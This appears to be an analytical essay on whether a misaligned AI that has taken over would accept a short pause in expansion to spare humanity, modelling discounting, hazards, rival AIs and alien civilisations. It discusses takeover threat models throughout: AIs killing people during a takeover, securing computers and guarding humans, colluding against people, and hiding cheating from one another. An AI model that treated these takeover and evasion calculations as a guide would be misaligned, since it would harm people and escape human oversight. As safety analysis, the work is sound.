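Waiting for the universe to cool raises the ceiling by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁰ at most (own calculation), but doesn't remove it. Removing it would take something like the scheme that the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1979, in which a civilisation does an infinite amount of computation with a finite amount of energy by thinking more and more slowly. The scheme needs structures that grow without limit. The event horizon rules those out, although Ord thinks they may be possible if w is above −1/3. Even if the scheme worked, the computation would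 slow over time, so its running total would grow far more slowly than an exponential, and the share lost to an early pause would still fall towards zero (own argument).

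## When the agent discounts the future

An AI would wait a trillion years for a colder universe only if it valued a benefit equally whenever it came. Premise 4 of the argument assumes this patience. An impatient AI loses more from a pause, but hardly any of the extra loss comes from reaching fewer galaxies.

The usual model of impatience is exponential discounting. An agent with discount rate r multiplies the value of anything that happens t years from now by e^(−rt). At 1 percent a year, a benefit that comes in a century counts for 37 percent of its full value, and one that comes in a thousand years for less than 0.005 percent. If the agent gets v(t) per year, its whole future is worth

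V = ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt, taken from now on.

Suppose it pauses for d years at its starting level, v₀, and then resumes. Everything after the pause comes d years late and counts for e^(−rd) times as much as before. During the pause the agent still gets v₀ a year. Its future is now worth

e^(−rd) × V + (1 − e^(−rd)) × v₀/r,

so it has lost

(1 − e^(−rd)) × (V − v₀/r).

The term v₀/r is the value of staying at the starting level forever. This is negligible for an AI whose industry is about to grow trillions of times larger, so the share lost is 1 − e^(−rd), or about rd for a short pause.

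The growth rate g doesn't appear in this result. If two AIs both discount at 1 percent, and one doubles its industry every month and the other every year, a month's pause takes 0.083 percent of the value of each one's future. The faster AI has a more valuable future, because it reaches its ceiling sooner, but it loses the same fraction of it. (The ceiling is still necessary. If growth never ended and g were larger than r, V would be infinite and the formula would give no answer.)

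The table compares this loss with the fraction of reachable galaxies that a month's delay makes unreachable. That fraction is one part in 66 billion, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ with Ord's rounded figure; own calculations).

| Discount rate per year | Share of value lost to a one-month delay | Multiple of the cosmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | 550 million |
| 1% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 55 million |
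| 0.001% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 55,000 |
| 0.000000018% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |

A higher discount rate increases the share of future value lost to a pause by reducing the value of the whole future. An AI that discounts at rate r and reaches a fixed yearly output K within a few years has a future worth about K/r. A short pause of length d removes a fraction of about rd, which comes to K × d, the same amount as without discounting. The discount rate therefore hardly affects the decision if the AI puts a single fixed value on sparing humanity. If it instead gains a value b in every year that people are alive, those gains add up to b/r, and it should accept the pause when b is more than rd × K. This threshold is lower for a more patient AI, so patience favours humanity in this case (own calculations).

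### Greenblatt's exception

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives three reasons why a slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough, and puts their combined probability at around 20 percent. One of them is impatience, which he excludes from his estimate of the loss from delay. For an impatient AI, a month's delay would mean a loss of much more than one part in a million.

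A loss of one part in a million per month corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012 percent a year. At that rate, a benefit loses half its value in 58,000 years (own calculations). This is extremely patient by human standards, since economists commonly use rates of a few percent. The exception therefore covers an AI with almost any discount rate that people have.

If only the cosmic loss counts, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its future for humanity would accept a delay of up to five and a half years. If it also discounts the future by 0.0012 percent a year, it would accept only 44 minutes, and at 1 percent a year about three seconds (own calculations). Moving eight billion people into shelters would take longer than that, so an impatient AI would have to care much more about humanity to wait. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that an AI's wish to keep humans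 alive would be worth more than a thousandth of its resources. If that means a thousandth of the value of its future, the AI would accept a month's delay at a discount rate of 1 percent a year. At 10 percent, it would accept the same delay only if it valued keeping people alive at more than eight thousandths of its future.

### Delay and distance

The Andromeda galaxy, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away. An AI at the edge of Greenblatt's exception, with a discount rate of 0.0012 percent, would value resources there at

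e^(−0.000012 × 2,500,000) = e^(−30) ≈ 10⁻¹³

of their undiscounted worth, even if its ships travelled at almost the speed of light. All the galaxies from Andromeda outward would together matter less to it than a trillionth of the Milky Way (own calculations).

An AI that discounts the future steeply enough for a month's delay to matter will find distant galaxies nearly worthless, because it would reach them so late. It still has reason to hurry, but only to use the Sun and the nearer stars. This weakens Soares's argument for speed, which is that an early start would reach more galaxies. An AI that values those galaxies must be patient, so it loses very little by starting a month late.

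The same trade-off holds at much lower discount rates. In the last row of the table, impatience and cosmic expansion contribute equally to the loss. The AI in that row values a galaxy reached midway through the arrival schedule, about 30 billion years from now, at less than half a percent of its full worth. To value that galaxy at even half its full worth, an AI would need a discount rate about an eighth as high, and impatience would then add only an eighth to the loss from cosmic expansion (own calculations).

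### Takeovers and deals

Greenblatt adds, without giving numbers, that most kinds of impatience make an AI takeover less likely in the first place. An impatient AI would care less about a prize that arrives only after a long struggle and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

A simple model gives some. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability p and starts to pay off T years from now. Humans offer a deal that starts today and gives the AI a share s of what a successful takeover would give it each year. If a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, the deal is better when

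s > p × e^(−rT).

With an even chance of success and a wait of five years, an AI with a discount rate of 50 percent should accept any share above 4 percent. The threshold rises to 30 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent, and to 49.997 percent at a rate of 0.0012 percent, which is almost the same as for an AI that doesn't discount the future (own calculations).

So Greenblatt is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is negligible at the discount rate where his exception begins. An AI that discounts the future by between about 0.001 percent and a few percent a year would be too impatient to spare people out of a slight wish to do so, yet patient enough to want a takeover almost as much as an AI that doesn't discount at all. His point offers little reassurance about such AIs.

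Impatience shrinks the prize. For a perfectly patient AI, the prize is all the stars in 20 billion galaxies, around 2 × 10²¹. An impatient AI values each star less the later its ships reach it. If the ships travel at nearly the speed of light, the stars beyond the Sun are worth about as much as 100,000 stars available today at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and about as much as 100 at 10 percent (own calculations). This smaller prize is closer to what people could offer, but the Sun alone gives off 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Unless the AI's wants are modest, people would have to offer it a share of future growth.

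Impatience could also make an AI attempt a takeover sooner. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of success today and would have a 90 percent chance in two years. It should wait unless its discount rate is above about 29 percent (own calculation). People would have a better chance of defeating the early attempt, but Greenblatt warns that failed takeovers could also kill many people.

### Impatience without a discount rate

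Greenblatt also mentions that several preferences other than impatience could act like a high discount rate. A deadline is one example. If an AI reaches its ceiling quickly and counts its output only over the next ten years, a month's pause removes the same share of value as it would under a 10 percent discount rate. The deadline would have to be about 83,000 years away for the loss to fall to one part in a million (own calculations).

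Caring about particular beings has a similar effect if those beings don't last. An AI built to help certain patients loses part of what it wants each time one of them dies during the pause, even if it doesn't mind waiting for everything else. A yearly risk of losing the whole future enters the formula in the same way as r.

Christiano's AI that wants the Earth itself for a datacentre is a different case. It would lose very little from a month's delay, because the Earth will still be there, but it can't accept permanently sharing the planet (own argument).

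### What today's models show

Researchers have tried to measure how language models weigh time, mostly by asking them to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that these forced choices separate preference from effort, attention and planning.

Two studies of how AI models value delayed rewards got conflicting results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 immediately or a varying sum after one to 60 months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with size while the exponential fit got worse. But the analysis left out models that gave no consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used rewards of roughly $25 to $85, found that most of the models it tested,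 including several that reason before answering, didn't trade delay against reward in the orderly way that discounting predicts.

It's also unclear whose impatience such answers reflect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a chatbot gave impatient answers about sums of up to 20 cents. Asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had applied a model of how people usually choose. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this explanation is plausible for a system trained on human writing.

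The discount rates that matter here are too low for these experiments to detect. An agent that discounts at 0.0012 percent a year would want only six cents extra to wait five years for $1,000 (own calculation).

If future AIs kept the hyperbolic shape, they would lose only a tiny share of their future's value from an early pause, despite their impatience about the next few years. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. With k at 0.1 per year, a benefit loses half its value in ten years, but resources in Andromeda still keep about one part in 250,000. Waiting another month for them reduces that remaining value by about 3 parts in 100 million. There are so many distant galaxies that they make up nearly all the value of such an AI's future (own calculations).

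### People who discount and people who die

Philosophers have long debated whether people should discount the future at all. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to value enjoyments less just because they come later, and attributed the practice to weak imagination. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared distance in time with distance in space, which nobody thinks makes an injury less bad. Later events may be less certain, or the people they harm may be richer, but Parfit thought those reasons should be counted separately and only where they apply. At 5 percent a year, one death today counts for as much as a billion deaths about 415 years from now (own calculation).

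In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting of moral goods, though they may have to compromise on this if their actions could affect an infinite number of people. A misaligned AI need not share their view and may discount the future at whatever rate its training happened to produce.

People who don't discount the future can still have a strong reason to hurry, because they will die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch a superintelligent AI if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, leaving them 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

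Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | launch at once |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
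| 50% | 1% | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

In the first two columns of waiting times, impatience favours a longer wait, the opposite of its effect on the AI. The difference comes from the term v₀/r, because people go on living their ordinary lives during a pause, while the AI gets almost nothing compared with what comes later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those lives are worth 18 discounted years and a successful launch is worth 33, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 to 44 percent (own calculations). If life after the launch is much better, people lose more by waiting, and a high enough discount rate can again favour an earlier launch.

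In a fuller version of the model, safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. Bostrom concludes that people should move quickly to that point and then pause briefly, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

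The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It converts the 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year (own calculations). That is still five million deaths for each month of delay, and no one can reverse those losses later.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper's premises in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the paper ignores future generations, measures people's well-being but mostly leaves out their other preferences, and says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches the AI.

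The title of Bostrom's paper limits it to existing people, but Häggström calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström's objection about preferences is the hardest to answer, because it applies even if only people now alive count. Many of them want humanity to continue after they die, and a calculation that counts only the years of their own lives leaves out that preference.

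## Hazards and rivals during the delay

People who put off launching a superintelligence may die while they wait. An AI doesn't age, but something could still destroy it or take its place before it expands. Premise 5 assumes that neither will happen during the pause.

Suppose an agent lives on one planet, faces a yearly probability h of losing its whole future there, and becomes safe once it has spread to other stars. If spreading takes T years, the agent gets that far with probability e^(−hT). A pause of d years gives the danger d more years to strike, which lowers the probability to e^(−h(T + d)). The agent therefore loses a share

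1 − e^(−hd)

of its expected future, or about hd for a short pause. This is the discounting formula with the hazard rate in place of the discount rate.

A pause does this much damage only if expansion would end the danger. Suppose the hazard rate is one in a million a year. If expansion would give the agent a billion safe years, a one-year pause loses an expected 1,000 years of full output. If the danger would follow the agent everywhere and never lessen, the agent can expect to last a million years whether or not it pauses, so the pause loses one year of full output, the same as for an agent in no danger (own calculations).

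Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a similar question about humanity in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. Whatever the speed of progress, humanity can survive in the long run only if the risk added up over all time is finite, so the yearly risk must eventually fall towards zero. When long-run survival is possible, faster progress through the dangerous levels makes it more likely. In this model, a pause adds d years at today's level of risk, and a permanent pause makes a catastrophe inevitable.

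The risk of taking a new step is separate from the risk of waiting. If every new technology is like a round of Russian roulette, waiting delays the next round without changing the odds. Fear of an accident with its first starships therefore gives an AI no reason to launch them sooner.

Waiting can even reduce the total risk. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology keeps getting more dangerous, while safeguards improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Humanity has some chance of surviving if technology advances slowly enough, but none if it advances too fast for the safeguards.

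Ord expects a civilisation with many independent settlements to be much harder to destroy, just as a species outlasts its individual members. Having many settlements protects much less reliably against war or a dangerous ideology, which he says could still spread between galaxies until cosmic expansion cuts them off from each other in about 150 billion years.

### Natural disasters

Expansion beyond Earth most reliably ends the dangers that strike a single planet. Toby Ord puts the total risk to humanity from nature at one in 10,000, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he estimates the risk over the next hundred years at one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, one in a million for asteroids and comets, and one in a billion for exploding stars.

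A risk of one in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year. That is 5,500 times the share of galaxies that a year's delay puts out of reach, or 5,000 times with Ord's rounded figure (own calculation).

Ord's estimate covers both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It leaves out pandemics, even those that start naturally. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that Ord doesn't class them as a natural risk because modern travel and medicine have changed how diseases spread. He also warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

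Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk of natural extinction is low. If nature had a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity every century, the chance of surviving the last 2,000 centuries would be about one in 500 million (own calculation). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the same reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to find the highest risk that fits the fossil record. Because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, they conclude that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000. When they count the two million years of the whole genus *Homo*, the risk is probably below one in 870,000. These are upper bounds, so the true risk may be much lower.

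An AI would probably be in less danger than people. A supervolcano threatens humanity mainly because ash and dust block the sunlight and crops fail, and an AI doesn't need crops. Excluding volcanoes, Ord's estimates put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in 100 million a year, which is 55 times the cosmic loss. Exploding stars add one in 100 billion, which is less than the cosmic loss (own calculations). The asteroid figure may also be too high for the near future. Ord says in the interview with 80,000 Hours that astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and that none will hit the Earth in the next century. Large comets are harder to spot in time.

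The AI could also remove most of the remaining danger before it paused by sending copies of itself to the Moon or a distant orbit, along with enough machinery to start again (own argument). This very small expansion would protect it from anything that can happen to one planet. The hazard formula would apply to the time before the first backup, and a pause after that would add little natural risk.

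Natural hazards are the smaller part of the risk to humanity. Ord puts the total existential risk this century, including dangers that people create, at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18 percent a year, or ten million times the yearly cosmic loss (own calculation). In his essay on advancing progress, published by Forethought, he points out that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, while progress seems to be adding larger risks.

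### Trading delay for safety

A pause that lowers those risks can easily be worth more than the galaxies it loses. Ord calculates that humanity should accept a year's delay if it improved the chance of reaching the launch date by one part in five billion. An equally small improvement in what humanity would achieve in each galaxy would also be enough.

During the extra year, humanity would face about a one-in-a-million chance of a natural catastrophe. To improve safety overall, the delay would have to reduce other risks by more than that. Counting the galaxies lost to the delay would raise that requirement by only about one part in 5,000 (own calculation).

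Bostrom similarly wrote in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By Ord's figures, the reachable volume takes 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent, so the same reduction in risk seems to justify a delay five times as long.

The two figures differ because Bostrom counts the time during which nobody lives in the galaxies, while Ord counts the galaxies that nobody can reach any more. Bostrom compares the delay with the lifespan of galaxies, which he puts at billions of years, and 1 percent of one billion years is 10 million. If an agent lives on the light of Sun-like stars, it loses starlight and galaxies at about the same rate, and a 1 percent gain makes up for about 26 million years of delay (own calculation). Bostrom's "over 10 million years" is consistent with all of these figures.

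An extra percentage point of survival probability is also worth more when that probability is low. An increase from 50 to 51 percent makes the expected future 2 percent larger, which is worth about 100 million years on Ord's measure (own calculation).

Both trades assume that a civilisation that survives the present danger will last for billions of years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. If the risk instead stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect about 550 more years, and a percentage point of safety now would be worth only five or six years of delay (own calculation).

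Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against that rule because many actions can change the long-term future in other ways. It says the rule would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. The objection doesn't strengthen the case for haste, since people could also use a pause to improve the future if humanity survives.

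An AI could make the same trade for its own sake. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that its expansion plan contains a fatal mistake, and a month of checking would halve that chance. Pausing for that month would gain it about 33,000 times what it lost to cosmic expansion (own calculation). This assumes that it couldn't do the checking while its industry grew.

### A second superintelligence

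An AI that spares humanity accepts the risk that people will build a second superintelligence, a risk it could otherwise remove. Soares warned about this in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought it would be hard to monitor people well enough to stop every attempt, since they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

Carl Shulman, who has written on AI and the long-term future, replied in the comments that supervision needs very few resources. An AI could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which would use little energy compared with a human body. The guards could also run the places where people live and the machines there.

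Suppose Shulman is too optimistic, and the guards use ten times as much power as the people they watch, or 1,000 watts per person. Guarding eight billion people would then take eight trillion watts. At the start, this would be 40 percent of an energy supply like humanity's and would delay an industry that doubles every month by about three weeks. Once the AI used the Sun's whole output, the guards would take about one part in 50 trillion (own calculations).

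These figures show that an AI could spare the resources for guards, but not how reliable the guards would be. If an AI is willing to give up a billionth of its future for humanity, the chance of disaster has to stay below one in a billion over the whole dangerous period. If that period is the roughly four years it takes the AI to reach the Sun's full output, the yearly risk from humans has to stay below about one in four billion (own calculation). Nobody has experience of guarding anything that reliably, and Christiano gave no calculation for his estimate that it would take less than a trillionth of a civilisation's resources.

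There are better reasons to think the danger would be small once the AI is well established. If people secretly built a second AI two years after the first one started, and both doubled monthly, the second would have about one 17-millionth of the first one's industry (own calculation). It couldn't simply outgrow the first AI, though it could still do damage out of proportion to its size, for instance by taking over the first AI's machines from within.

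An early pause is more dangerous, because the AI's lead stops growing while people may still be working on a competitor. The AI would be wise to post guards and take control of the large computers before stopping its factories (own argument). Christiano also thought that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, because they might carry out threats to make people back down, or might find no other way to be sure of their own safety. The argument that restraint requires few resources applies mainly to an AI that has already won.

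### Two AIs and one prize

Christiano noted that a few days' delay matters little if all the AIs wait, but an AI that waits alone can end up with a much smaller share.

Suppose two AIs have equal industries, double every month and use the same limited stock of matter. As matter runs short, both slow down in the same proportion, so the ratio between their holdings stays fixed. They therefore divide the whole stock in that ratio without any fighting (own calculation). If one of them pauses while the other completes m doublings, the AI that paused gets a share of

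1 / (1 + 2^m).

The table shows what this means for pauses of different lengths (own calculations). Without a pause, each AI gets 50 percent.

| Length of pause | Share of an AI that pauses alone, monthly doubling | Share of an AI that pauses alone, yearly doubling | Loss of the whole prize if both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49.4% | 49.95% | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 48.6% | 1 part in 66 billion |
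| 1 year | 0.024% | 33.3% | 1 part in 5.5 billion |

If two equally large AIs double in size every month and only one pauses for a month, its share falls from a half to a third. If it pauses for a year, its share falls to about one part in 4,000. If both pause for the same time, each still gets half, and they lose only the tiny part of the universe that moves out of reach during the delay.

Even a one-day pause loses the AI more than 1 percent of what it would have had, which is over 20 billion times the cosmic loss for a day (own calculation). Growth speed also matters here, although it doesn't affect the share that a lone AI loses. At yearly doubling, a month's pause reduces the AI's holdings by about 3 percent instead of a third.

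The result depends on how the resources are divided. If the AIs fight and the larger one wins, an AI that has fallen behind by a factor of two may get nothing. If each already owns a region and the other respects that ownership, an AI that pauses loses only time, as in the original argument.

Rivalry could lead to humanity's death even if both AIs would rather keep people alive. Suppose people survive only if both AIs pause for a month, and each AI values their survival at a share b of the prize. If both pause, each gets half the prize plus b. An AI that breaks the pause gets two thirds of the prize but loses b. Without enforcement, each will keep to the pause only if b is more than a sixth of the prize. But both would be better off under an enforced pause if b is more than about one part in 130 billion (own calculations). Between those values, people's survival depends on whether the AIs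 can make an agreement that holds.

### Could AIs agree to wait?

One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and the gains from taking the biosphere apart, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another answered that AIs could trade with people too, and that it wasn't clear why they would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans. A third put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80 percent, but expected such groups to act together against humans anyway. He compared them to the colonial powers, which kept fighting each other while they conquered everyone else.

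An agreement among AIs therefore ends the race without necessarily saving anyone. But one AI that cared about people would be enough, because it could compensate the others for waiting. If everyone paused for a month, they would lose one part in 66 billion of the prize, so the caring AI could compensate all the others with less than that (own calculation). They might demand much more once they knew what it wanted, and the final amount would depend on bargaining.

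The parties also have to notice cheating quickly. If industry doubles every month, an AI that secretly kept growing for one day longer than its rival would gain about 0.6 percent of the prize, and one that kept growing for a month longer would gain 17 percent (own calculations). Factories need power and give off heat, so a large industry that kept doubling would be hard to hide. If each AI promised to restart its own growth as soon as it saw the other cheat, a cheater could gain only what it built before the other noticed.

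Research would be easier to hide than factories. If one AI used the pause to cut its doubling time from 30 days to 29, it would be almost three times as large as its rival after the rival's 44th doubling. That would give it 74 percent of the prize (own calculation). The parties would have to monitor research as well as factories, or share what they learned.

The two rivals could instead agree on their final shares in advance. Neither would gain by growing faster, as long as both expected the agreement to hold. But if one became a thousand times stronger than the other, it might refuse to hand over what it had promised. A credible agreement would probably have to keep the rivals close in size, or build its enforcement into machines that neither could change (own argument).

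Claims to the stars raise the same problem. If a star belongs to whoever reaches it first, a fleet that leaves a day after another, from the same place and at the same speed, will find every star taken unless the first fleet had too few ships to claim them all. Even a one-day pause could therefore leave an AI with nothing outside the solar system.

For distant targets, when ships leave matters much less than how fast they travel. At half the speed of light, a ship takes 20 years to reach a star ten light years away, so one that leaves a month later must be 0.4 percent faster to arrive at the same time. For a galaxy a billion light years away, it must be faster by only about one part in 24 billion (own calculations, ignoring cosmic expansion). Under a first-come rule, leaving early would therefore help mainly in the race for nearby stars. The AIs could remove that advantage by dividing up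 the nearby stars another way before anyone launched, for instance by drawing lots.

### Rival civilisations

A society of AIs that had agreed to wait would still be in a race if other civilisations were expanding towards it. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues use the term "grabby aliens" for civilisations that spread quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. Such civilisations leave less for anyone who starts later.

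Bostrom warns in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody will have settled large parts of it before we arrive. Ord estimates that a civilisation of our own time could compete with us for some of the same galaxies if it is now within 33 billion light years, twice the radius of the affectable universe.

Astronomers haven't seen any such civilisation, but this is only weak evidence that none is on its way. A civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when its first light arrived here. Ord, who credits much of the theory of such expansion to S. Jay Olson, also describes how a civilisation could stay hidden. It would settle each galaxy but delay any visible activity until the light could no longer escape from the region it would eventually occupy. Other civilisations would then discover it only when it reached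 their own galaxies. A patient civilisation might lose little by waiting.

Suppose two civilisations start at the same time, a distance D apart, and both expand at almost the speed of light. They meet halfway. If one starts d years late, the other covers d more light years before they meet, and the border moves towards the late starter by half that distance. A one-year delay therefore moves it by about half a light year. At half the speed of light, it would move by a quarter of a light year. (Because the distances are comoving, the expansion of space doesn't change this result.)

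To turn this into a share, suppose the late civilisation has neighbours in every direction, all about a distance D away. Its final territory is then roughly a ball with a radius of D/2, and a delay of d years shrinks the radius by d/2 light years. The share of the volume lost is

3 × (d/2) / (D/2) = 3d/D,

with D in light years (own calculation). This is the formula for the cosmic loss with the distance to the neighbours in place of the distance that light can still travel. It is an approximation, since the borders are not exactly round and the neighbours wouldn't all have started at once.

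We don't know how far away any neighbours are, so the table uses three assumed distances (own calculations).

| Distance to neighbours | Share lost to a one-month delay | Share lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million light years | 1 part in 400 million | 1 part in 33 million |
| 1 billion light years | 1 part in 4 billion | 1 part in 330 million |
| 10 billion light years | 1 part in 40 billion | 1 part in 3.3 billion |

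Greenblatt's estimate that a delay of less than a month loses well under a billionth still holds if the neighbours are at least a few billion light years away. If they are one billion light years away, a month's delay loses a quarter of a billionth, and the loss reaches a billionth after four months instead of five and a half years. At 100 million light years, the loss reaches a billionth after 12 days.

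These losses are much smaller than those in the race between two AIs on Earth, even though the aliens never agree to wait. The two AIs compete while their industries are still doubling, so a month's lead makes one twice as large as the other. Civilisations that meet in space are no longer doubling and grow only as fast as their ships can travel. Their starting dates could easily differ by 100 million years, which would move the border between them by 50 million light years, 100 million times as far as a one-year pause would move it (own calculation).
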